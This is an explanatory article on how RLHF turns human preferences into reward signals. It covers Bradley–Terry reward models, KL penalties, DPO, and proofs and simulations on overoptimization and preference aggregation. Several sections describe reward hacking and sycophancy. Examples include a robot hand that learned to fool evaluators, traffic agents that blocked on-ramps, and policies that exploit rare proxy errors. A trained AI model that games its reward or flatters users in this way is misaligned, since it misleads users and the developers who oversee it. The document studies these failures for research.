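# Making reward signals track human preferences: evidence on data, evaluation and the detection of failure

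## How human judgments become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of the models' answers. A language model first learns to predict text, mostly from the web, and a good predictor is not necessarily a good assistant. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A developer wants the model to know about the misconception, but not to assert it in half of its answers. RLHF therefore adds a later stage of training, in which people compare answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind they choose. Researchers first applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) called it the central method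 for finetuning the leading language models, and named GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat as examples.

Developers turn human judgments into an automatic score and train the language model against that score, so people do not judge each answer during training. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. Any automatic score that replaces human judgment is a proxy. The usual proxy is a reward model, a second model trained on people's choices to predict, as a number, how much people would prefer an answer. Developers also use model judges (language models that compare or grade answers), rubrics (written lists of criteria for a judge to score against) and the ratings that users leave in a product.

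Some tasks need no such substitute, because a program can check the answer to a sum or run tests on code. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert says developers use preferences when there is no right answer, as with the tone of an explanation or the quality of a poem.

### Why people cannot do the scoring themselves

Lambert calls the collection of preference data the most opaque part of modern training. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, remains a useful example because its developers published so much about it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes hiring about 40 contractors to write and judge answers. In the last stage of training, the policy wrote some 256,000 answers in batches of 512. Each batch had to be scored before the policy was next adjusted, so a run consisted of about 500 rounds of writing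 and scoring.

The contractors could have judged this many answers. It comes to 6,400 each, and they ranked a comparable number when they supplied the training data for the reward model. But they could not have judged the answers in 500 separate sittings, with the computers idle in between. Ouyang and colleagues also could not have reused the judgments for a second run, because a changed policy writes different answers. They trained policies of three sizes, in several variants, and scored all of the policies' answers with one reward model.

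### From choices to scores

The policy, or an earlier version of it, first writes two or more answers to a prompt. A labeler then compares two of the answers and picks the better one, and the recorded choice is a preference label. Developers ask for comparisons because, as Lambert notes, people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not yet write the better one themselves. Ouyang and colleagues saved time by having each labeler rank between four and nine answers, since a ranking of nine answers provides 36 pairwise comparisons. They collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

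To turn choices into numbers, most developers rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952. It gives every answer a score, and makes the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depend only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

In the formula, x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers and r is the score. If the two scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. It predicts that people choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time if the scores differ by 1, and 88% of the time if they differ by 2.

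The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer now produces a single number. Training adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of this loss over all labelled pairs:

$$L=-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}}$$

The preferred answer is y_w and the other is y_l. The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores y_w 1 point above y_l, and 1.31 if it scores y_w 1 point below. Training adjusts the model more in the second case.

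The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding 100 points to every answer to a given prompt changes no prediction. Labels that compare answers to the same prompt therefore don't give scores for different prompts a common zero. A single label also records which answer someone preferred but not how strongly. The reward model can infer strength only from how consistently people choose, so it can't tell whether a 60% preference comes from people who are nearly indifferent or from a group in which six in ten strongly prefer one answer and the rest strongly prefer the other. Casper and colleagues object that current techniques treat such disagreement as noise, so the majority's preference wins.

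Developers usually check a reward model by its ranking accuracy, which *Elephant in the Room* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2024) defines as the share of labelled pairs in which the model scores the chosen answer higher. Guessing would achieve 50%. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues reached 72.4% on labelers whose choices they had been trained on and 69.6% on other labelers, which is not far from the rate at which two labelers agreed with each other.

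### Training against the score

The next step is to adjust the policy so that its answers score higher. If the developer does nothing else, the result can be useless. Casper and colleagues report that language models trained in this way often learn to write nonsensical text. The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

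Here π is the policy in training, π_ref is the policy it started as, and β sets the weight of the penalty. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measured in nats. To calculate it, one takes answers from the new policy, works out how many times more likely each has become since the start, and averages the logarithms. An unchanged policy is at 0 nats, and at 1 nat a policy's answers are typically about 2.7 times as likely as they were. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty is there to keep the policy near the kind of answer on which the reward model is accurate and to stop it from settling on a single high-scoring answer.

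In practice the penalty can be quite weak. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02, so an answer that had become 22,000 times as likely as at the start (10 nats) would have lost 0.2 points of reward. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 0.2 means the higher-scoring answer is preferred 55% of the time. A stronger penalty does not necessarily help. When they raised β a hundredfold on their smallest model, the reward dropped, and the model still did worse than before on some standard language tests. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran simulations in which a large reward model stood in for the labelers. They found that the penalty had much the same effect on quality as stopping training early, though they add that this result could be sensitive to their settings.

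A developer can also use a reward model without altering the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers to a prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Increasing n increases the amount of optimization, and Gao and colleagues tested values up to 60,000. Researchers commonly calculate the KL divergence of best-of-n as log n − (n−1)/n, which gives 0.6 nats for 4 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000.

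Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this formula is an upper limit on the divergence, though many papers had assumed it was the exact value. Their counterexample is a policy with two equally likely answers. As n grows, best-of-n returns the better one nearly every time, and the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. For long answers the formula is usually close, because any exact wording is improbable and the same answer rarely turns up twice. They also proved that best-of-n beats a single fresh answer, by the reward model's scores, at most n/(n+1) of the time, or 80% for n = 4, because the fresh answer has a 1 in n+1 chance of being the best of all n+1 answers.

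Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does away with the separate reward model. It starts from the fact that the penalised objective has a known best solution, in which each answer's starting probability is multiplied by e to the power r/β and the results are rescaled to add up to one. Solving that equation for the score gives β log(π/π_ref), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The extra term cancels in any comparison between two answers to the same prompt. One can therefore put the log ratios straight into the Bradley–Terry loss in place of the scores, and train the policy directly on the labelled pairs:

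$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here σ is the same logistic function as before. The KL penalty has no separate term, but *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that it is still present implicitly through the starting policy. DPO needs no new answers or scoring during training, so it is much simpler to run. However, it depends on the same preference labels as RLHF, and Liu and colleagues consider the quality of those labels the most important concern for methods of this type. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that optimizing too hard still causes problems without a reward model.

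### Where the signal can go wrong

Between what people want and what the trained policy writes, the signal can go wrong in three places.

Elicitation error is the difference between what people want and what they answer when asked. The contractors who labelled answers for InstructGPT were not the customers who had written the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups could have understood a prompt differently. The contractors' judgments also depended on their instructions, which told them to prioritize helpfulness to the user when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Sometimes people also can't see enough to judge correctly. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand that was trained to grasp an object using feedback from evaluators who watched two-dimensional images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and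 the object, because on the screen that looked like reaching for it.

Even a careful comparison can lose information. Casper and colleagues imagine an option that evaluators always recognise as worth 1, and a rival worth 10 that they mistake for worthless 60% of the time. Preference labels will favour the option worth 1, because it wins most of the comparisons. Lambert adds that preferences drift over time and depend on how the question is framed, so there may be no fixed quantity for the labels to record.

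Fitting error is the difference between people's answers and the proxy's score. The InstructGPT reward models disagreed with the human label on more than a quarter of test pairs, although some of those will be pairs on which people also disagree with each other. One cause of fitting error is that a single number has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and anything else that influenced the labeler. Another is that many different scoring rules fit the same labels. If the confident answers in the training data are also mostly the correct ones, a reward model can reproduce the labels by rewarding confidence. More labels of the same kind would not correct this, because the confident answers would still mostly be the correct ones.

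Optimization error is the difference between the quality indicated by the proxy's score and the quality produced by training against it. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, which Gao and colleagues quote as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." If an answer's score is its true quality plus a random error, and both follow bell curves of equal width, selecting for high scores selects for both quality and lucky errors. The calculation by Gao and colleagues implies that only half of any gain in score is then a gain in true quality.

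In that simple case, quality still improves, but more slowly than the score. Overoptimization is the stage at which quality falls while the score keeps rising. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes it as an extreme form of Goodhart's law, and Gao and colleagues observed it in their simulations. Simple random error cannot cause such a fall. A likelier cause is that training moves the policy towards answers unlike those the labelers saw, where the reward model is least reliable. Developers therefore often collect on-policy data, meaning comparisons between answers from the current policy.

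Reward hacking occurs when training raises the proxy's score in ways that do not serve its purpose. This can happen even when the reward model predicts labelers' choices perfectly. If labelers prefer answers that confirm their own opinions, such a model will give flattery a high score, and training will produce sycophancy, meaning answers that tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. The fault then begins with how the judgments were elicited, and optimization makes it worse. Finding a bad outcome after training therefore does not establish where the fault arose.

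Other authors classify these problems differently. Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF into those of human feedback, the reward model and the policy, and place reward hacking under the reward model. *Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and other Sequence Models* uses the categories of model misspecification, ambiguous preferences and reward misgeneralization. For judging evidence, it is more practical to sort errors by what a researcher must do to observe them. A fixed set of labelled pairs is enough to find mistakes on ordinary answers. To find mistakes that appear only after training has changed the answers, a researcher needs a trained policy, or at least strong selection among many samples, which is why Lambert calls ranking accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". Asking people to judge the trained policy is a sensible check, but Casper and colleagues point out that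 the reward model also learned from human approval, so the check and the training are likely to fail on the same answers.

| Kind of study | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proofs | Optimization error, given assumptions about how the proxy differs from the truth | The actual size of elicitation and fitting error |
| Simulations with a known true reward | Fitting and optimization error | Elicitation error, because a model supplies the labels |
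| Studies of annotators | Elicitation error | Fitting and optimization error, unless the researchers also train on the labels |
| Training experiments | Optimization error, and fitting error if the runs differ only in the proxy | Elicitation error that the final judges share with the labelers |
| Benchmarks of fixed answer pairs | Fitting error | Optimization error, and any elicitation error in the benchmark's own labels |
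| Tests of failure detectors | Fitting or optimization error of a kind the researchers already know | Elicitation error in the labels that define a failure |
| Failures in deployed products | The combined effect of all three errors | Usually, the share of each error in the failure |

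## Mathematical results on when a proxy is safe to optimize

A mathematical proof can cover every policy that training might produce. The proofs in this section compare a proxy with a true reward, which is the score each answer would get if a developer could write down exactly what people want. Researchers assume something about how the two differ, then work out what happens to the true reward as training raises the proxy's score. Some researchers conclude that almost no proxy is safe to optimize and others that certain errors help, largely because they make different assumptions about the errors and how far training goes.

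For a single prompt, a policy's average reward is each answer's reward weighted by the probability that the policy writes it:

$$J_r(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)$$

Moving 1% of the probability from one answer to another changes the average reward by 1% of the gap between their rewards. Several of the proofs depend on this.

### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set the strictest standard. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies that it puts in the wrong order:

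$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi_1)>J_{\text{true}}(\pi_2)\quad\text{but}\quad J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_1)<J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_2)$$

If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising its average score can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three equally important rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. If the robot could choose at random whether to clean a room, instead of always or never cleaning it, the two-room proxy would be hackable too. It would score cleaning only the attic (1 point) above cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic half the time (0.5 points), although the second earns more true reward (1.5 points rather than 1).

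Language models choose their answers at random, and training adjusts the probabilities by small amounts. Skalse and colleagues proved that if a set of policies allows small adjustments in every direction, an unhackable proxy must rank those policies in the same order as the true reward. The only exception is when a reward is constant across the set, in which case it provides no signal for training.

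A proxy can rank every answer correctly and still be unsafe to optimize. Suppose answers A, B and C have true rewards of 10, 5 and 0, and a proxy scores them 10, 1 and 0, so its ranking accuracy is 100%. A policy that always writes B has a true reward of 5 and a proxy score of 1. A policy that writes A 30% of the time and C otherwise averages 3 on both. Training that moves from the first policy to the second raises the proxy score but lowers the true reward. To rule out every reversal of this kind, the proxy must also preserve the relative sizes of the gaps between the answers' true rewards. For a given prompt, it must therefore equal the true reward multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant.

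The general argument also uses mixtures. If a proxy is unhackable, one policy is best under both rewards and another is worst under both. Mixing these two in varying proportions gives every level of reward in between, so any third policy matches some mixture on the true reward and some mixture on the proxy. If those mixtures differed, a mixture halfway between them would score higher than the third policy on one reward and lower on the other, which would make the proxy hackable. The mixtures must therefore be the same, so the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

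Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help, because both sets still allow small adjustments in every direction. So does the set of policies within a given KL divergence of the starting policy. Skalse and colleagues showed that for any finite set of policies, some unhackable proxy differs from the true reward. A developer choosing among ten saved versions of a model has a finite set, but the theorem is no reason to think the developer's own reward model is one of the unhackable proxies.

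Real reward models will practically never meet this standard. Failing it is not necessarily a problem, because the definition counts any reversal, including those that training would never encounter. In the example with A, B and C, training to the end would settle on A, which is best under both rewards. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

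### Low error on the answers people have labelled

A proxy can be accurate on average over the answers the starting policy writes, which is roughly what a test set measures, and still be unsafe to optimize. For example, suppose ordinary answers are worth 1 or −1, equally often, and a reward model scores all of them perfectly. Once in a million times, the starting policy writes a bad answer worth −5, and the reward model scores it 10.

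The reward model's mean squared error is then about 0.0002, and its scores correlate with the true reward at 0.9999. A test on 100,000 pairs of answers has an 82% chance of containing no bad answer. Yet the policy that maximizes the proxy always writes the bad answer, and the true reward falls from 0 to −5. The regret, or shortfall from the best achievable true reward, is 6 points. A KL penalty as strong as InstructGPT's would not prevent this. Always writing the bad answer gives a KL divergence of 13.8 nats, which is a penalty of 0.28 points at β = 0.02, while the proxy's score rises by 10.

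More labels of the same kind help only if there are enough to include the rare answers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* links the possible gain to the number of comparisons, and reports that Zhu and colleagues (2023) proved a related result for simple reward models. As the number of labels grows, the fitted reward converges on the true one, but a policy trained on it can still fail. A policy trained on a pessimistic version of the fitted reward succeeds if the data cover the relevant answers well enough.

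*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a starting policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on that policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the starting policy's. This definition excludes absurd proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed, and doesn't count an improvement that is smaller than hoped as hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the same definition.

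One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is lower when commutes are longer, and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate when all the cars drive as people do. After training on the proxy, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps to the motorway, so traffic on it sped up but the cars on the ramps never arrived.

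Laidlaw and colleagues also proved a lower limit on the change in true reward. Let ρ be the correlation under the starting policy, and let G be the gain in average reward, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the starting policy. Then

$$G_{\text{true}}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\left(G_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right),\qquad \chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-1\right]$$

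The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the policy has moved. It averages how many times more likely each answer has become, without taking logarithms as KL divergence does. The policy that always writes the bad answer has made that answer a million times more likely, so its χ² is about a million. The theorem's square-root term is then 15, and the limit is 10 − 15 = −5, which exactly matches the fall in true reward. The example is therefore as bad as the theorem allows for a proxy with that correlation.

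The formula requires a high initial correlation and a policy that doesn't make rare answers much more common. It guarantees an improvement only if the right-hand side is above zero, and a developer who can't observe the true reward can't calculate ρ exactly. In a simulated RLHF experiment that used a larger reward model as the true reward, unrestricted training reduced that reward from 16.4 to 9.2. The best KL penalty raised it to 16.8 and the best χ² penalty to 16.9. This difference is smaller than the variation between KL runs, so the experiment gives little reason to switch to χ² for quality, although the χ² runs were more consistent.

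The type of penalty matters more for agents that take many steps. The usual penalty compares the policy's choices at each step with those of the starting policy, but small changes in each choice can together lead the agent into very different situations. In an insulin-dosing simulator, the best KL penalty on individual choices left the true reward at −73,400, no better than the starting policy's −72,600. A χ² penalty on how often the policy reached each state and took each action there raised it to −47,600. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, penalizing choices and penalizing these frequencies are equivalent.

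### Extreme errors and the KL penalty

The bad answer in the example would lose if the KL penalty were strong enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) describe a case where no penalty is strong enough. They write the proxy as true quality plus an error, and assume the error has a heavy tail under the starting policy, meaning the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Very large errors are then rare, but much less rare than under a bell curve.

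Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, so the starting policy writes an answer with an error above 1,000 once in a billion times. If training raised the total probability of such answers to 1%, the average proxy score would rise by at least about 10 points, and the KL divergence from the starting policy would be 0.15 nats. If training instead raised the probability of errors above a million to 1 in 100,000, the gain would still be at least 10 points, but the KL divergence would be only 0.0003 nats. A policy can therefore gain any amount of proxy score with almost no KL divergence by going further into the tail. Almost all of its answers are the same as before, so if true quality has no heavy tail of its own, average quality barely changes.

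The trick stops working when the error has a light tail. If the chance of an error above t is e to the power −t, gaining the same 10 points requires about 10 nats, however rare the answers are. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error and true quality are independent and both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, then true quality rises without limit as the penalty weakens. The KL penalty therefore needs a proxy whose errors are rarely extreme and are independent of the answer's quality.

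Evidence suggests the first condition holds, at least for two open reward models. Kwa and colleagues had the Starling 7B reward model score 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched for word sequences with unusually high scores. Producing the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have required more than 13 nats of divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03 points. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it can't rule out rarer and larger errors. A developer can remove the risk by capping the proxy's score, unless very high scores can be real, as with the profits of a stock-trading agent.

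Independence is much less plausible. If labelers reward confidence, for example, the error will be largest on confident wrong answers. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the errors average zero at every level of quality, but only answers of middling quality have any errors. Nearly all the highest scores then belong to middling answers with positive errors, so stronger selection doesn't find the best answers. They think some such dependence between error and quality explains why Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall in their simulations, although they can't rule out heavy-tailed errors in the reward models used there. They argue that under either explanation, the KL penalty alone can't account for the success of RLHF.

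### Labels from people who want different things

The results so far take the true reward as given. When people disagree, their preferences have to be combined somehow, and the usual method of fitting a reward model combines them by a rule that nobody chose. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that influences a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as the labeler's identity, the instructions they followed or a passing mood.

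Suppose 60% of users gain 1 point from answer A compared with answer B, and 40% lose 5 points. On average, A is worse by 1.4 points (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4). If everyone labels the pair without error, 60% of the labels favour A. The reward model then scores A higher, because the labels don't record how strongly each user prefers one answer to the other.

Some noise in the labels helps. If each person follows the Bradley–Terry formula, those who gain 1 point from A choose it 73% of the time, and those who lose 5 choose it less than 1% of the time. Only 44% of labels then favour A, so the reward model correctly scores B higher. But it learns a gap of 0.24 points instead of the true average of 1.4, because a strong preference can't push anyone's chance of choosing B above 100%.

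Which option most labels favour depends on the size of the minority and on how sensitive people are to differences. If the minority is 30% of users, A is still worse on average, by 0.8 points, but 51% of the labels favour it. In the original group, 53% of the labels favour A, despite its lower average, if everyone becomes twice as sensitive to differences. This is because the strong preference was already nearly certain to show in the labels, so only the weak one becomes more visible.

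With more than two answers, the result also depends on which other answers are compared. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, given unlimited labels on randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. Suppose the labels are free of error and the pool also contains an answer C, which everyone finds slightly worse than B. The 60% majority prefers A to B to C, and the other 40% prefer B to C to A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, so it averages 70% and ranks above A, which would have come first if C were not in the pool. As *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out, a Borda ranking can fail to rank first an option that beats every other one head to head.

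The rule also gives labelers a reason to misreport. If the majority falsely label C as better than B, B wins only 40% of its comparisons, and A returns to first place.

The fitted ranking matches average welfare when the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, independently of the others. This describes careless labelling fairly well, but not a population in which some answers matter enormously to a few people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose mostly wealthy users would rather not read about grants for poorer students. They also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average welfare from comparisons of this kind, even with unlimited data. A developer would therefore need other information, such as how strongly each person feels, rather than just a better fitting procedure.

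Hidden context can also come from the developer. Anthropic's public preference data combine helpfulness labels with harmlessness labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of these prompts, compared with 4% for one trained on the harmlessness labels and 25% for one trained on both. They reduced the 25% to 13% by learning a range of possible scores for each answer and judging the answer by the low end of the range.

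### The worst-case loss of average welfare

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much this can reduce average welfare. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that some population gets half the average utility it could have had. Each person's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1. When choosing between two answers, each person follows a Bradley–Terry formula based on the gap between their own utilities for the answers, multiplied by a number s (β in the paper). A higher s means that people choose more consistently. At s = 1, a person picks the best possible answer over the worst 73% of the time, and at s = 5, 99% of the time.

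If each person labels only one pair, every method has a distortion of at least

$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

which is about 1.1 at s = 1 and 2.5 at s = 5. The cause is the curve in the Bradley–Terry formula. If the chance of choosing an answer rose in a straight line with its utility, averaging the labels would also average the utilities, and enough labels would identify the best answer. Because the line bends, populations with different average utilities can produce identical labels, and no method can tell them apart.

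Methods differ in how much worse they do than this minimum. Gölz and colleagues compared RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy whose answers no rival policy can beat more than half the time. In their analysis, DPO gives the same results as RLHF.

| Method | Distortion with no limit on how far the policy moves | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At least about s, and at most a multiple of s² | Grows at least exponentially with s, and can be infinite if the two answers in a pair are not sampled independently |
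| Nash learning | About s/2 | About s/2 |
| Any method, with one label per person | At least about s/2 | At least about s/2 |

A KL limit makes RLHF worse, which is surprising because developers add it for safety. A likely reason is that without a limit, only the top-scoring answer matters, but with one, the policy has to divide its probability among several answers according to the gaps between their scores, and the pooled labels distort those gaps.

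These bounds describe the worst case and give little information about the loss in a typical population. That loss depends on how much people differ and whether those who differ also care more, both of which researchers have to measure. The bounds are still useful for comparing methods, because Nash learning keeps its guarantee regardless of the population, the starting policy or how the developer samples pairs.

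### Accurate rewards that teach slowly and errors that help

A proxy has to move the policy as well as rank its answers. In the simplest model of training, each answer has an adjustable number that determines its probability, and that number changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y)-\bar r\bigr)$$

where r̄ is the policy's current average score. An answer gains ground if it scores above the average, and it gains faster if the policy already writes it often.

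Suppose a reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly but scores all of the policy's answers between 0.50 and 0.51. The scores differ so little that training hardly changes the policy. A reward model that makes some mistakes but spreads its scores from 0 to 1 could improve the policy faster. Razin and colleagues (2025) proved that the training gradient is almost zero when a reward model's scores vary little across a policy's answers, according to the summary in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026). Ranking accuracy can't detect this problem because it ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Multiplying all the scores by 100 would widen the gaps, but it wouldn't fix a reward model whose scores vary much less on some prompts than on others. The variation also depends on which answers the policy writes, so a reward model can suit one policy and not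 another.

Shang and colleagues used the same equation to sort reward errors by their effect on training. The most familiar harmful error is scoring a bad answer above the best one. A subtler one is giving a middling score to a bad answer that the policy produces often, which can delay training even if the policy never converges on that answer.

An error is usually harmless if the answer's wrong score is still below the policy's average, because training makes that answer less likely anyway. The exception is when the answer is actually the best one. Another proof shows that errors are also harmless on answers the policy almost never writes, but it covers only a fixed length of training. It is consistent with the example of the one-in-a-million bad answer, which describes the policy with the highest possible score, because training may take a very long time to reach that policy. The probability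 below which errors are harmless shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so the proof is reassuring about short training runs but much less so about long ones.

The most surprising category is proxy errors that speed up training. Suppose the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre answer 0.8 and everything else −1, and the policy initially writes the best answer 0.1% of the time and the mediocre one 10% of the time. Under the true reward, the mediocre answer's logit initially grows 89 times as fast as the best answer's. The policy soon writes little else, so its average reward is close to 0.8, the best answer becomes even rarer, and progress nearly stops. A proxy that wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1 prevents this, because only the best answer is then above average. Shang and colleagues proved that the time saved grows without limit as the best answer's initial probability approaches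 zero.

A similar effect appeared when a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, was trained to follow two instructions at once. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. If one instruction was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. If the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In other cases, partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so the theory doesn't give a simple rule for when to award partial credit.

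To choose a proxy on this basis, a developer would need to know which answers the policy already writes and which of them are mediocre. As a partial solution, Shang and colleagues tried a version of ranking accuracy that ignores mistakes likely to be harmless. It usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with those results stayed below 0.4.

### Assumptions that fail for real language models

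Several of these proofs treat each prompt separately. Gölz and colleagues assume that the policy can choose the best mix of answers for every prompt, and Shang and colleagues analyse a single prompt. A real language model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so rewarding flattery on one topic can increase it on others. An error that is harmless because the policy rarely writes the affected answer may become harmful if training on similar answers makes that answer more common. Shang and colleagues show that learning the mediocre answer need not hinder learning the best one if the model represents the two in similar ways, but that training may never reach the best answer if the model represents them in opposing ways.

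The Borda result assumes that developers choose pairs evenly from a fixed list of answers. In practice the policy generates the answers, so a common type of answer counts for more, and the mix changes whenever the developer collects labels on a newer policy. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* relays a similar objection from Dai and Fleisig (2024), that elections have a short list of separate candidates, while a language model's possible answers are innumerable and related to one another. A reward model must also estimate scores for answers that no one has compared, which the theorem does not cover.

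The negative results also describe what could happen to a policy under enough optimization. Kwa and colleagues note that the policies in their proof are only one family that scores highly, and that the course of training determines whether a model becomes one of them. Real training takes a limited number of small steps from a particular starting point, so researchers have to train policies and measure the true reward to find out how soon it starts to fall.

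## Simulations in which the true reward is known

To find out when training starts to do harm, researchers need the true reward of many answers at many stages of training. Collecting that many human judgments is expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the labelers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which OpenAI had trained on human choices for InstructGPT, and treated its scores as the true reward. Such a model is called a gold reward model, and its score is the gold reward.

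The gold model scores pairs of the policy's answers and labels the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. A smaller reward model, the proxy, learns from these labels, and RLHF then proceeds as usual. Afterwards the researchers score the policy's new answers with the gold model to see how much of the gain in proxy score is real. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 comparisons and varied the size of the proxy from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They set the starting policy's average gold reward to zero, so a negative value means that optimization left the policy worse than it started.

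### The overoptimization curve

Gao and colleagues optimized the policy by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. Both methods led to overoptimization. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, a simple formula describes how the gold reward rises and falls with each method:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
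| Gold reward | d(α − β·d) | d(α − β·log d) |
| Value of d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is lost | 4 times the KL at the peak | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

The constants α and β depend on the proxy, and the last two rows follow from the first by calculus.

Best-of-n rarely loses its whole gain in gold reward, because its KL divergence grows slowly with the number of samples. By the usual formula, best-of-16 is only 1.8 nats from the starting policy. If the gold reward peaked at 400 samples (5 nats), losing the whole gain would take more than a billion samples per prompt. KL divergence can grow much faster in reinforcement learning, because each update starts from the previous one. Without a penalty, it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

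Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain. It can't hold near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that it also fits policies trained without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward. But a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the evidence for a rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for the formula's logarithm.

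Gao and colleagues attribute the two constants to different kinds of error. Selecting answers whose proxy scores are too high by chance lowers α. They think β mostly reflects the proxy's errors on answers unlike those in its training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Larger proxies had a smaller β, but in reinforcement learning α hardly changed with size, so a larger proxy mainly postponed the fall in true reward.

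Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest true reward at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy did not exploit the proxy sooner. It gained less from optimization because it started from a higher true reward. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes.

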